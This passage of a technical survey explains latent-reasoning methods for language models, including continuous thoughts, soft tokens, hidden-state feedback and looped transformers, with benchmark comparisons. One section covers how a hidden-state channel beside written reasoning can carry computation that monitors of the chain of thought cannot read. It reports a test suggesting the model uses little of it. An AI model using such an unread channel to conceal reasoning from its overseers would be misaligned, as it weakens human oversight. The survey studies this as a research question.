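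multiplexing loss = average over k of KL(target for zₖ ‖ softmax(W uₖ / τ))

KL is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. W is the matrix the model normally uses to turn a hidden state into token scores, and τ controls how sharply the distribution peaks. The model converts thoughts this way only in training. When it answers questions, it feeds the thoughts forward as ordinary hidden states.

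The unequal weights preserve the order of the tokens. If 5 appears twice in a step, each possible pair of positions gives it a different total weight. With equal weights, the target would record only how often each token appears. Order matters less in practice than the theory might suggest, since the order of an equation is often easy to guess from its parts. Equal weights still reached 54.2% on Llama 3.2 1B, compared with 57.2% for decreasing weights.

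MUX also uses an alignment loss like CODI's. Without this kind of loss, MUX scored 48.7% on Llama 3.2 1B and SIM-CoT scored 31.6%, which suggests that SIM-CoT gets much of its accuracy from the CODI loss.

The next table compares the methods' accuracy on GSM8K. Most figures come from Suleymanzade and colleagues, who reran some methods and copied other results from earlier papers. All SIM-CoT results are for SIM-CoT added to CODI.

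| Model and training solutions | Direct answer | Written steps | Coconut | CODI | SIM-CoT | KaVa | MUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, equations | 19.1% | 44.1% | 34.1% | 43.7% | 42.6% | – | 48.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, equations | 30.9% | 61.6% | 45.3% | 55.6% | 56.1% | 56.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, equations | 38.3% | 71.5% | – | 60.8% | 62.3% | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, equations | 39.5% | 71.7% | – | 61.1% | 64.1% | – | 68.1% |
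| GPT-2, sentences | 19.1% | 34.2% | 24.9% | 34.1% | 30.9% | – | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, sentences | 30.9% | 53.2% | 24.2% | 47.9% | 28.4% | 55.7% | 57.2% |

KaVa and the 1B versions of MUX use 24 thoughts, while the other latent methods generally use six. With six, MUX scores 56.7% on equations and 50.3% on sentences. Suleymanzade and colleagues report that MUX was the best latent method in all 32 of their comparisons, but these didn't include KaVa on the 3B model. Kuzina and colleagues had reported a slightly higher score for KaVa on that model than MUX's, in a setup where written steps also did better (73.2%).

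Differences of a point or two in this table mean little, because results for the same method vary more than that between research groups. Coconut scores 45.3% here on Llama 3.2 1B, but 33.2% in the tests by Wei and colleagues.

On GPT-2, MUX beats the written steps it learned from. Suleymanzade and colleagues suspect that its targets help the model generalize. Shen and colleagues saw a related effect with CODI, which fitted its training problems much less closely than the model with written steps but did better on arithmetic problems from other collections. MUX's advantage on GSM8K disappears with larger models trained on equations, where written steps lead by 3.6 to 6.5 points.

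In the last row, KaVa and MUX both beat written steps on Llama 3.2 1B, but this apparent exception relies on a weak written baseline. The same model reaches 61.6% when trained to write equations instead of sentences, and none of the latent methods match that.

### Computing the thoughts in parallel

Using 24 thoughts was practical for KaVa because it computes them in parallel, using a technique called Jacobi iteration from an earlier method, PCCoT. The model starts with placeholders for all 24 thoughts and updates them together in a single pass. It then repeats the update two more times so that each thought can reflect changes in the others. Training takes three passes for the thoughts instead of 24. MUX uses the same technique in its 24-thought version.

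This saving reduces sequential depth. Kuzina and colleagues note that with as many rounds as thoughts, the procedure is the same as CODI's, and with no rounds the thoughts are just pause tokens. Three rounds allow a chain of only three dependent updates, however many thoughts there are. KaVa therefore computes more in parallel with its 24 thoughts than CODI does with its six, but its sequential chain is shorter. KaVa's higher accuracy suggests that GSM8K doesn't require much depth, or that CODI makes poor use of the depth it has.

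*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) also computes thoughts in parallel. It runs the same layers repeatedly over all the latent positions and trains a separate block of positions on each written step.

Yerram and colleagues remove the problem altogether by calculating the thoughts from the text. In their method, C-MTP, each thought is the average of the embeddings of a few consecutive tokens from the written solution. All the thoughts are then available before training starts, so one forward pass is enough. The model learns to predict the tokens in the next group, with the loss

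−Σᵢ Σ log P(t | x, u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁), where the inner sum runs over the tokens t in group i

To answer a question, the model samples several tokens from one distribution, averages their embeddings and uses the result as the next thought. On Llama 3.2 1B trained on equations, with two tokens per thought, C-MTP scored 62.1% on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems, and CODI scored 60.3%. CODI scored higher than C-MTP when the training solutions were written in sentences. During training, C-MTP always continues from thoughts calculated from a correct solution, but when answering, it continues from its own, so errors accumulate, and longer solutions require more thoughts that can be wrong.

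### Longer solutions and harder problems

All these methods depend on written solutions. Coconut without its stages did no better than a model that answers directly, and MUX's accuracy fell from 48.2% to 32.7% in one test when none of its thoughts had a written step as a target. The methods can therefore compress written reasoning, but the results don't show that they can discover new ways to reason.

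Most of the experiments also use the same training data, about 385,000 grade-school problems that GPT-4 generated from GSM8K. In the equation-only version, solutions average about 25 tokens, and most have between two and six steps. Qwen3-8B wrote far more tokens per problem on the competition problems used to test Abstract Chain-of-Thought.

Yerram and colleagues tested continuous thoughts with more realistic solutions. They had the models they were training write solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, and these averaged about 350 tokens. Both CODI and C-MTP fell to roughly 35% of the accuracy of written steps. CODI has a fixed number of thoughts, which may be too few for such long solutions. But C-MTP produces more thoughts as the solution gets longer, so a shortage of thoughts can't fully explain the result. Yerram and colleagues conclude that tests on short, structured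 solutions have made continuous thoughts seem more useful than they are in practice.

Abstract Chain-of-Thought came much closer to matching written reasoning on competition problems, though it used a larger model, reinforcement learning and tokens from a fixed vocabulary. This suggests that the failure on MATH may come more from how researchers train continuous thoughts than from a general limit on unwritten reasoning.

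Solutions in MATH are free-form and have no markers between steps, so methods that pair each thought with a step, such as SIM-CoT, can't use them directly. *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) replaces the pairing with a looser match between thoughts and a set of prototypes, which made it possible to train Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B on MATH. On GSM8K, the method improved on CODI by 9.18% with a larger model and generated less than half as many tokens as written reasoning.

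Suleymanzade and colleagues also trained MUX on a task other than word problems, deciding whether five cards can make 24 by adding, subtracting and multiplying from left to right. MUX scored 88.7%, compared with 84.3% for written steps and 78.6% for Coconut. The puzzles are small, with numbers from 1 to 5, but a model has to keep track of many possible totals.

There is less evidence outside mathematics and logic. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) trained Coconut and CODI on CommonsenseQA as well as on mathematics, using models up to Qwen3-4B. Suleymanzade and colleagues left CommonsenseQA out of their tests because earlier studies had found that latent methods' results on it varied widely from run to run.

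## Soft tokens and hidden-state feedback without distilled steps

A model can also pass richer information between positions without learning to reproduce a written solution step by step. It can take as input a blend of several possible next words instead of a single sampled word. It can also take the sampled word together with the hidden state, whereas Coconut replaces the word with the hidden state.

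### Blending words instead of choosing one

Before it samples, a model has a probability p(v) for every token v in its vocabulary. A soft token is the average of all the token embeddings e(v), weighted by these probabilities:

s = Σᵥ p(v) e(v)

Suppose the model gives "add" a probability of 0.6 and "subtract" 0.4, and that embeddings have only two numbers, (2, 0) for "add" and (0, 4) for "subtract". Then

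s = 0.6 × (2, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 4) = (1.2, 1.6)

Sampling would send on either (2, 0) or (0, 4) and discard the other option. The soft token contains both.

Soft Thinking, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, feeds soft tokens into existing models without further training. It isn't obvious that this should work, because an ordinary model has never received such blends. Kumar, Kaloga and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs*. A transformer is a continuous function of its input, so a small change to an embedding should produce a similar hidden state. They accept that this doesn't make every point between two word embeddings useful.

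Soft tokens are attractive because they might let a model pursue several lines of reasoning at once. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) disputes that Soft Thinking works this way. When the model is confident, the soft token contains very little of the alternatives. If "add" has a probability of 0.95, the soft token is (1.9, 0.2), which is close to the ordinary embedding of "add". Even when the probabilities are more even, the model may respond mainly to the most likely word and leave the alternative in the soft token unused.

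### Why reinforcement learning needs randomness

Reinforcement learning makes the choices in a model's better attempts at a question more likely. For a sampled token, the update is

weight change ∝ A × ∇ log p(token)

where A measures how far the attempt scored above the average, and ∇ log p(token) is the direction that makes the token more likely.

Soft tokens don't fit this scheme because the model calculates them without sampling, so the same question always gives the same sequence, as it does with CODI. If the model also picks its answer deterministically, all the attempts are identical and A is zero. If it samples the answer, training can still adjust the soft tokens to favour good answers, but every attempt follows the same line of reasoning. The soft tokens themselves also have no log p.

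Butt and colleagues (2025) treat soft tokens as choices that reinforcement learning can optimize, which becomes possible when the model adds random noise to them. Let u = s + σε, where ε is a vector of normally distributed random numbers and σ sets the amount of noise. The noisy input then has a log-probability density:

log p(u | s) = −‖u − s‖² / 2σ² + constant

If the model calculates s = (1.2, 1.6), noise might change it to u = (1.3, 1.5) in one attempt. If that attempt scores above average, training moves s towards (1.3, 1.5). The noise also makes attempts differ, so trying a question many times can raise the chance that at least one is right.

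Abstract Chain-of-Thought avoids the difficulty because the model samples its invented tokens with ordinary probabilities, so Ramji and colleagues can add those tokens' log-probabilities to the answer's. Reinforcement learning therefore needs the model to sample its steps, but the steps don't have to be readable.

### Moving through the space of embeddings

Geometric Latent Reasoning (GLR) rests on the idea that inputs near real token embeddings should remain meaningful to the model. Unlike Soft Thinking, it does train on written solutions, but it uses them as a rough path. Kumar and colleagues add a small layer, g, that predicts how the input embedding changes from one word of the solution to the next. If eᵢ is the embedding of the i-th word, m the number of words and hᵢ₋₁ the hidden state from which the model would predict that word, the loss is

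movement loss = (1/m) Σᵢ γⁱ⁻¹ ‖g(hᵢ₋₁) − (eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁)‖²

The factor γ is at most 1. Values below 1 reduce the penalty at later positions, so later steps can deviate further from the text. To answer a question, the model takes a fixed number of latent steps, adding the predicted movement to its previous input at each step, and then writes ordinary text.

Qwen3-1.7B was fine-tuned with GLR on 10,000 maths problems. With 10 or 20 latent steps, its correct answers on MATH-500 took a median of about 350 steps, counting both latent steps and text. The same model fine-tuned on written reasoning took about 2,000. Under a limit of 512 steps, GLR with 10 latent steps solved over 40% of the problems, while the written version solved almost none because it ran out of steps. Under a limit of 4,096, written reasoning caught up and often did better.

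Most of those 350 steps are still text. Ten latent steps can't do the sequential work of some 1,650 missing tokens, so much of the missing text was probably unnecessary. Results on SVAMP also suggest this. Most of its problems need only simple arithmetic, yet the written versions used a median of 500 to 700 tokens on the ones they solved, while GLR used about 100. A model trained to write more briefly might save many of the same tokens. But the latent steps do have an effect. When Kumar and colleagues turned them off in the trained model, its correct answers on GSM8K took about 1,000 tokens, compared with fewer than 200 with five or ten latent steps.

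The latent inputs drifted away from the words they were meant to approximate. Kumar and colleagues paired each latent step with the most similar point in a written solution and compared the embeddings by cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors in the same direction and 1 for perpendicular ones. By the last step, the average distance was above 0.98. The ten vocabulary tokens nearest to a latent input matched the words around its paired point less than 0.3% of the time. The latent inputs drifted about equally far whether the answer was correct or incorrect, so closeness to the written path doesn't explain why the method works. Accuracy fell with 80 or 100 latent steps, so the model seems to be limited in how long it can continue without text. Kumar and colleagues suspect that small errors accumulate.

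### Sending the hidden state along with the word

The Full-bandwidth Transformer writes every token as usual and adds a second channel beside the text. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, combine the final hidden state h from the previous position with the embedding e of the token the model has just sampled:

next input = (Wₕ h) ⊙ σ(W₉ e)

Wₕ and W₉ are learned matrices. The function σ turns each number in W₉e into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, so the sampled word controls how much of each part of the hidden state reaches the next forward pass. For example, if an entry of Wₕh is 5 and the matching entry of σ(W₉e) is 0.2, the next pass receives 1.

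Hidden-state feedback passes results from the top layer back to the bottom layer without writing them out as text. In one test, a text gives a required count and a completed count, then some irrelevant lines, and ends with "Status:". Without feedback, the input at the final colon is only the embedding of a colon, and a simple classifier given that input did no better than chance at telling whether the counts matched. With feedback from the previous position, it was right 99.6% of the time. Wang and colleagues caution that the model may not use all the information a classifier can find.

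Since the model still predicts ordinary text, it can learn from ordinary text and needs no worked solutions. As with Coconut, though, each input depends on the hidden state before it, so exact training would be slow. Wang and colleagues use several parallel passes instead, much as KaVa does:

1. Run the model on the plain text and keep the final hidden state at every position.
2. Shift these states one position to the right, combine them with the token embeddings and run the model again on all positions at once.
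3. For some of the training data, repeat the second step with the new hidden states.

Each pass has its own next-token loss. The first 75% of training uses a single pass to save compute. A model trained with at most two passes became unstable when feedback continued for longer. In a run of 200 billion tokens, using three passes on 3% of the training batches fixed this. At 400 billion tokens, a model trained with the same mix became unstable again, but using three passes throughout the last quarter of training worked.

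### Better scores and slightly shorter reasoning

Wang and colleagues trained models with one billion parameters. The table gives scores after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The last two columns are for the same model, trained on 400 billion tokens with about 1.5 times the usual compute. The coding scores estimate the chance that at least one of three attempts works.

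| Benchmark | Standard, 400 billion tokens | Standard, 1 trillion tokens | Full-bandwidth, feedback off | Full-bandwidth, feedback on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4% | 70.1% | 68.1% | 70.7% |
| MATH-500 | 46.4% | 47.4% | 45.4% | 49.0% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 44.9% | 50.0% | 45.7% | 46.4% |
| MBPP (coding) | 40.3% | 41.9% | 40.2% | 41.4% |

Feedback improved scores on all four tests and reduced generation speed by only about 2%. The 3.6-point gain on MATH-500 is 18 problems, so some of it may be chance. In a version with less multi-pass training, turning feedback on lowered the MATH-500 score from 46.0% to 45.4%.

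Before instruction tuning, feedback did not reliably improve accuracy on MATH-500, but it often shortened the reasoning when the prompt contained no worked examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that the hidden state carried intermediate results that the model would otherwise have had to write. The effect was not always large. In benchmark tests of the base model, the median answer length on MATH-500 was 467 tokens with feedback and 486 without, while on HumanEval it was longer with feedback, at 108 tokens compared with 96.

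Raschka writes that the shortening disappears after instruction tuning, while Wang and colleagues describe it as less pronounced. They suspect the cause is the training examples, which came from models that reason entirely in text. A model trained to imitate them will write out every step, even if it could carry some of those steps in its hidden state. Training the model on its own answers might preserve the shorter style, but they have not tested this.

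Raschka also points out that Wang and colleagues did not check whether adding ordinary layers would shorten the reasoning just as much. Without that comparison, the shorter reasoning could be due to the model being more capable in general.

The closest evidence on this comes from Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), who propose a related design in *Attention Latent Feedback*. They trained the Full-bandwidth Transformer at three sizes, up to four billion parameters, and at each size it predicted unseen text better than a standard model. At the largest size, its average accuracy over seventeen tasks was 46.3%, compared with 45.1% for the standard model and 47.0% for their own design. Their design lets each part of a layer read the previous position's outputs from the same depth and above, instead of only the final hidden state.

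The final hidden state may be a poor choice to feed back because it mainly serves to predict the next token, which the next position receives anyway. When Xiong and colleagues fed back a single state, the one from the seventh of eight blocks worked best in one model, and the one from the eighth of ten worked best in another.

Xiong and colleagues' method takes about 25% more training compute, and they report that using this extra compute to train a larger ordinary model works about as well. This suggests that feedback doesn't clearly save training compute when developers can enlarge the model. However, the comparison measures how well models predict text, so it doesn't show whether extra layers would shorten written reasoning. A larger model also does more computation for every token it generates, while their method adds only about 1%. At a fixed model size, a standard model needed 1.18 times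 as much training text to match the Full-bandwidth Transformer and 1.38 times as much to match Xiong and colleagues' design.

### Readable text beside an unread channel

The Full-bandwidth Transformer writes a complete chain of thought in ordinary words, but a second chain of computation can run through the whole answer without depending on those words. Redwood Research therefore counts all of this second chain as unwritten depth. Wang and colleagues warn that their design makes written reasoning harder to monitor.

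The channel is wide, since Wₕ preserved 1,530 of the hidden state's 1,536 dimensions in the model that Wang and colleagues inspected. For a 420-token answer from their 24-layer model, the unread chain of computation could be about 10,000 layer applications long.

Their model seems to use very little of that length. Wang and colleagues took four answers to MATH-500 problems, averaging 420 tokens, and tried to reconstruct the model's KV cache from the text alone. Three parallel passes, which allow a chain of at most 72 layer applications, recovered the keys and values to within about 1.2%. The reconstruction agreed with the original on the most likely next token at 99.88% of positions. Three passes should not have come this close if the model had been carrying a long hidden calculation from the start of the answer to the end.

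Four answers from a small model are limited evidence, and training with three passes gives the model little direct practice at using longer chains. Reinforcement learning on complete answers could reward the use of longer chains. It would be easier to apply here than to soft tokens, because the model still samples every word and can record its probability. But developers often train on attempts from a slightly older version of the model and need to know how likely the current version is to write the same words. Calculating this probability exactly requires rebuilding the current model's hidden states one position at a time. Wang and colleagues propose reusing the old model's hidden states or approximating the new ones with a few parallel passes, but they have not tried either in reinforcement learning.

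## Looped models: running the same layers several times

A looped model feeds its final hidden state back into its earlier layers while still computing the same token, whereas the Full-bandwidth Transformer passes that state on to the next token. The simplest looped model runs all the layers of an ordinary transformer again before producing a token.

### Repeating the whole stack

Nanbeige4.2-3B, the open-weight model that runs its 22 layers twice, works this way. Let e be a token's embedding, F the whole stack of layers and h(r) the hidden state after r passes. Then

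h(0) = e

h(r) = F(h(r−1))

and the model predicts the next token from h(2). The second pass uses the same weights but a different input. Layer 1 first receives a plain embedding, then a hidden state that already contains information from the rest of the text. Mozer and colleagues' example of the river bank shows why this could help. On the second pass, attention in the lower layers can draw on the meaning of "bank" that the upper layers reached on the first.

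*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (Nanbeige LLM Lab, 2026) uses two passes because more passes improved the model only slightly, slowed training considerably and made it less stable. The base model scores 92.7% on GSM8K, compared with 85.9% for its predecessor, Nanbeige4-3B. The lab also enlarged and improved the training data, so this difference doesn't show how much looping contributed.

Separate layers can each learn a different operation, so the model's effective depth of 44 does not make it equivalent to a model with 44 separate layers. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026), which compares four repeated layers with twelve separate ones, includes the same caveat about its own effective-depth figures.

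Looping also differs from the recurrence in a classic recurrent neural network, which processes a text one word at a time and updates a single state. The earlier formula, s(t) = f(s(t−1), x(t)), describes such a network when t counts words, whereas r in a looped model counts passes over the same word. A recurrent network applies f 1,000 times in a row to process 1,000 words, while Nanbeige4.2-3B processes them with a chain of 44 layer applications. As Raschka points out, the looped model still uses attention to move information between words.

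Looped transformers date back to the Universal Transformer of 2018, which repeats a single layer. The number of passes can be fixed or vary by position. When it varies, a small trained function produces a halting probability for each position at each pass, and the model stops processing a position once the sum of its probabilities exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, a position with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 would stop after the third pass, and one with a first probability of 0.95 would stop after the first. A maximum loop count limits the computation if the sum stays low.

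### Huginn: looping only the middle

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, on 800 billion tokens. It has only eight layers. The first two run once, the middle four run repeatedly, and the last two run once. The researchers chose this layout because earlier studies had found that the first and last layers of ordinary language models have distinct functions, while the middle ones are largely interchangeable.

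Let x be the text, P the opening layers, R the core, C the closing layers and r the loop count. Huginn computes

e = P(x)

s₀ = random numbers

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r

p = C(sᵣ)

where p contains the probabilities for the next token. At each position, e and s are vectors of 5,280 numbers. Before every loop, the model joins them into one vector of 10,560 numbers, and a learned matrix reduces this to 5,280 for the core layers. With 32 loops, the effective depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132.

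The input e enters again at every loop so that the model keeps working on the same problem. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, which needs the data at each step to improve its current solution. An old method for finding square roots has the same structure:

sᵢ = (sᵢ₋₁ + e/sᵢ₋₁) / 2

To find the square root of 9, set e to 9. Starting from 1, the method gives 5, then 3.4, then 3.02. Starting from 2, it gives 3.25, then 3.01. Both sequences approach 3 only because every step uses 9. If 9 were used only at the start, later results could not be compared with it.

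The loop starts from a random state so that the result will not depend on the starting point, as in the square root example. Geiping and colleagues started Huginn from several random states on the same text and found that its hidden states followed similar paths. They also trained models whose core layers received the current loop number, but those models could not benefit from more loops than they had trained with.

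### Which tasks benefit from more loops

The loop count varied at random during training, averaging about 32, so the finished model can run with different counts. The table shows percentage accuracy on multiple-choice tests with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | Chance | 1 loop | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 loops | 32 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science facts) | 25 | 47.1 | 80.0 | 92.1 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
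| PiQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50 | 55.3 | 65.0 | 73.5 | 75.8 | 76.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 25 | 24.1 | 28.0 | 35.2 | 37.7 | 38.2 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 25 | 29.3 | 43.5 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 65.2 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 25 | 23.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 31.3 | 31.4 |
| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous references) | 50 | 49.4 | 55.2 | 55.6 | 57.8 | 59.4 |

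SciQ levels off after eight loops, and PiQA and ARC-Challenge gain about three points after that. MMLU stays near chance up to eight loops, rises six points by 16 and then stops improving. HellaSwag gains nearly seven points after eight loops, although an early version of the paper describes it as close to its peak by then. WinoGrande is the only test here that gains more than 1.5 points between 16 and 32 loops.

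Looping helps more with grade-school maths. When Huginn wrote out its steps and Geiping and colleagues accepted answers in any format, it scored 0% on GSM8K with one loop and 42.1% with 32. A version that averages the weights from late in training reached 47.2% with 64 loops. The one-loop scores are a poor guide to how ordinary models perform, because Huginn almost never ran with a single loop in training. Geiping and colleagues therefore trained an unlooped version on 180 billion tokens, and it scored 2.2%. Huginn scored 10.2% at the same point in training, but it had used far more computation per token.

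The amount of information in the prompt also affects how many loops are useful. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops with no worked examples in the prompt, about 20 with one example, and about 32 with 25 to 50 examples. This suggests that the extra loops help the model use the information in the prompt.

Looping helps less when a question depends on a fact the model never learned. On OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, Huginn's accuracy rose from 38.2% to 49.2% when the prompt supplied a relevant fact. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) similarly found in controlled experiments that looped and unlooped models stored about the same amount of knowledge, roughly two bits per parameter, but the looped ones were much better at combining facts.

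Huginn's loops also don't replace written steps. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) changed Huginn's instructions to suppress written reasoning on GSM8K and found that accuracy was significantly lower than with written steps.

### Stopping when the prediction settles

*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each loop takes time and, in a standard implementation, adds keys and values to the KV cache. Running a fixed 32 loops for every token therefore wastes time and memory on tokens that need only a few.

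Geiping and colleagues gave Huginn a stopping rule that needs no extra training. The model computes its next-token probabilities after each loop and compares them with those from the loop before. It stops when

KL between pᵢ and pᵢ₋₁ < 0.0005

where KL is the measure of difference between distributions used earlier for MUX. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens. If another loop raises the likelier one from 90% to 91%, the divergence is about 0.0006 and the model continues. If it rises only to 90.5%, the divergence is about 0.0001 and the model stops. The rule detects that a prediction has stopped changing, which can happen when it is wrong.

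On MMLU questions asked as ordinary chat, Huginn averaged 3.5 more loops per token on moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. With early stopping, its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell only from 5.63 to 5.56.

Stopping early leaves gaps in the KV cache. If one token stops after six loops and the next runs for ten, the second token needs the first token's keys and values for loops seven to ten, which were never computed. Huginn uses the keys and values from the first token's sixth loop instead. This works because the same weights produce the keys and values on every loop, so entries from different loops are compatible.

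Huginn can also start each new token from the previous token's final state instead of random numbers. This saves one or two loops on average, again without extra training. The model then carries a state from token to token, as a recurrent network does, in addition to looping on each token.

### Ouro's exit gate

Ouro is a family of looped models that Zhu, Wang and colleagues trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. The version with 2.6 billion parameters applies its 48 layers four times, for 192 layer applications per token. After each pass, a small trained component called the exit gate turns the hidden state into a probability of stopping, λ. The chance of first stopping at pass t is

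P(t) = λₜ × (1 − λ₁) × … × (1 − λₜ₋₁)

and the last pass receives whatever probability remains. The model doesn't stop at random. It adds up P(1), P(2) and so on, and stops at the first pass where the total reaches a threshold q.

Suppose the gate gives λ values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 for the first three passes. The probabilities of stopping at the four passes are then 0.2, 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16, and the running totals are 0.2, 0.6, 0.84 and 1. With q = 0.5, the model stops after two passes, and with q = 0.9 it runs all four. By changing q, developers can trade accuracy against computation without retraining the model.

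The gate tends to become useless if it learns only from prediction errors. Later passes usually predict better at first, so training shifts probability towards the last pass. That pass then receives more of the training signal and improves further, until the gate always chooses it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues counteract this by minimizing, for each token,

Σₜ P(t) ℓₜ − βH(P)

where ℓₜ is the prediction loss after pass t. H is the entropy of the stopping probabilities, which is highest when they are evenly spread, and β sets how strongly training favours an even spread.

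They then freeze the language model and train the gate alone. Its target for the probability of continuing is

σ(50 × (improvement − 0.005))

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The improvement is the amount by which the latest pass reduced the loss, or zero if it didn't. A reduction of 0.05 gives a target of 0.90. The researchers intend targets near 0 to tell the gate to stop, but with these settings a pass that brings no improvement still gets a target of 0.44. So does a pass that makes the prediction worse. The gate therefore gets only a weak signal to stop.

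It may not save any computation in practice either. Raschka notes that the code released on Hugging Face runs every pass before selecting an output, which in effect fixes the loop count at four. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) also counts four loops for every token in its tests of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking.

### Choosing which tokens to process again

Mixture-of-Recursions, a 2025 design, repeats a group of layers between separate first and last layers. A small router uses each token's hidden state to set how many passes the token gets. Because the hidden state reflects the context, the same word can get one pass in one sentence and three in another.

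Raschka describes two versions. In token-choice routing, the router assigns each token one, two or three passes before the looping begins. In expert-choice routing, each pass selects the tokens it will process, and tokens left out skip all later passes. The expert-choice version can use the results of earlier passes, while the token-choice version has to predict how much computation a token will need. In both versions, the router and the layers are trained together.

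A newer design, TaH2, learns from direct measurements of whether another pass helps. *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (You, Fu and colleagues, 2026) first added Ouro-style looping to Qwen3-1.7B and compared its predictions after one and two passes. The second pass changed the loss by no more than 0.001 for 52.3% of tokens and raised it by more than that for another 21.7%. About a quarter of tokens improved noticeably, compared with about half under Huginn-style looping.

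TaH2 handles each token as follows:

1. Run the token through all the layers.
2. Give a small network, the decider, the token's embedding, its new hidden state and the most likely next tokens with their probabilities.
3. Stop if the decider puts the probability of continuing below 0.5. Otherwise, combine the hidden state with the original embedding and run the layers again, up to a set maximum.
4. Average the predictions from all the passes, weighted by the decider's stopping probabilities.

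During training, a token that stops goes through one more pass, which serves only to measure what stopping cost. The decider learns from the difference

gain = ℓₘ − ℓₘ₊₁

where ℓₘ is the loss after pass m. Ouro's gate learns from what the latest pass achieved, while this measure shows what the next one would achieve. You and colleagues label tokens for another pass in order of gain until they account for 99% of the total. When they labelled every token with any gain at all, average accuracy on AIME competition problems fell by 1.9 points, probably because very small gains are mostly noise.

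Selective looping was more accurate than looping on every token and, when limited to two passes, used less computation. Over ten benchmarks, a version of TaH2 that always used two passes averaged 39.4% and used 1.99 times as much computation per token as an unlooped model. With the decider and a maximum of two passes, TaH2 averaged 40.6% and used 1.21 times as much computation as the unlooped model. Raising the maximum to eight passes increased the average to 42.5% and the computation to 2.37 times the unlooped model's. In sample answers to maths and coding problems, the model used fewer passes on equations and final code than on the explanations before them.

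You and colleagues also wrote serving software that can process requests with different loop counts together, so skipping passes saves time as well as arithmetic. When the software handled one request at a time, answers took 1.34 times as long as the unlooped model's, compared with 2.35 times when every token went through two passes.

The Ouro and Huginn versions in these tests averaged between 36.4% and 38.4%, close to the unlooped model's 37.7%. You and colleagues made these versions by adding loops to a model that had already finished its main training, so the results don't show how TaH2 compares with the original Ouro and Huginn, which were trained with loops from the start.

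### Small puzzle solvers

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), both from 2025, use repeated layers to solve Sudoku, mazes and the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI, which is unrelated to the ARC science questions above. HRM has about 27 million parameters and TRM about 7 million. Like Huginn, they apply a few layers many times to a hidden state and feed in the puzzle again along the way. They produce a whole grid instead of the next word, and their developers train a separate model for each type of puzzle. For ARC-AGI, the training data includes the worked examples that accompany the test puzzles. A Sudoku model is trained without any text and cannot write sentences. Its score shows that repetition can make up for a small number of parameters when the rules are fixed and the whole problem fits in the input. A language model also needs a large store of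 facts, which looping does not provide.

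## How looped models are trained

Training sends an error signal backwards from a model's predictions and uses it to adjust each layer's weights. In a looped model, the signal passes through the same weights once for every loop, so small effects compound. A hidden state that grows by 10% per loop is 21 times as large after 32 loops, while one that shrinks by 10% per loop falls to 3% of its original size. The error signal can grow or fade in the same way. A looped model can also end up with the same hidden state whatever the input, or with later loops that add nothing useful to the first.

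### Huginn's recipe

Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn to predict the next token in ordinary text, without any special worked solutions. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random loop count r. This takes two draws, with σ = 1/2 and r̄ setting the average count:

   τ ~ Normal(log r̄ − σ²/2, σ), then r ~ Poisson(e^τ) + 1

2. Run the core layers r times from a random hidden state.
3. Calculate the prediction loss after the last loop only.
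4. Send the error signal back through the last eight loops and stop there.

The loop counts average about 32. Roughly half are below 30, but a few are much higher. Sending the error signal back through only the last eight loops makes these long runs practical, because the memory needed for training no longer depends on the number of loops. In a training step with 32 loops, the first 24 affect the prediction, but the error signal doesn't reach them. They still improve because all the loops share the same weights. The opening layers also learn at every step, because their output enters every loop.

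Huginn also needed an unusual arrangement of normalization, the operation that rescales a hidden state to a standard size. Most transformers normalize the input to attention and then add the result to the hidden state. Huginn normalizes the sum as well:

new x = norm(x + Attention(norm(x)))

It does the same around the feedforward network, so the hidden state can't keep growing from loop to loop. Geiping and colleagues found that most arrangements worked about equally well in small models, but that the large model needed this one.

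According to *Closing the Loop* (Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues, 2026), Huginn's first large run stalled when its hidden states became the same for every token, which makes a model predict the same thing everywhere in a text. Late in the successful run, Huginn's GSM8K score kept rising with 32 loops but stayed near zero with one, so the loops were contributing.

Huginn's normalization doesn't suit every looped model. When Marchenko and colleagues used it in a model that runs a 24-layer block four times, the loss stalled at about 7.4, compared with about 2.0 for more conventional arrangements. The error signal at the first 23 layers was at least 100,000 times weaker than at the last one, so in effect only one layer was learning. Huginn's core has just four layers, which may be why it avoided this problem.

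### Keeping the hidden state from exploding

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, looked for the cause of the explosions and designed a looped model, also called Parcae, that prevents them. They write each loop as

hₜ₊₁ = A hₜ + B e + R(hₜ, e)

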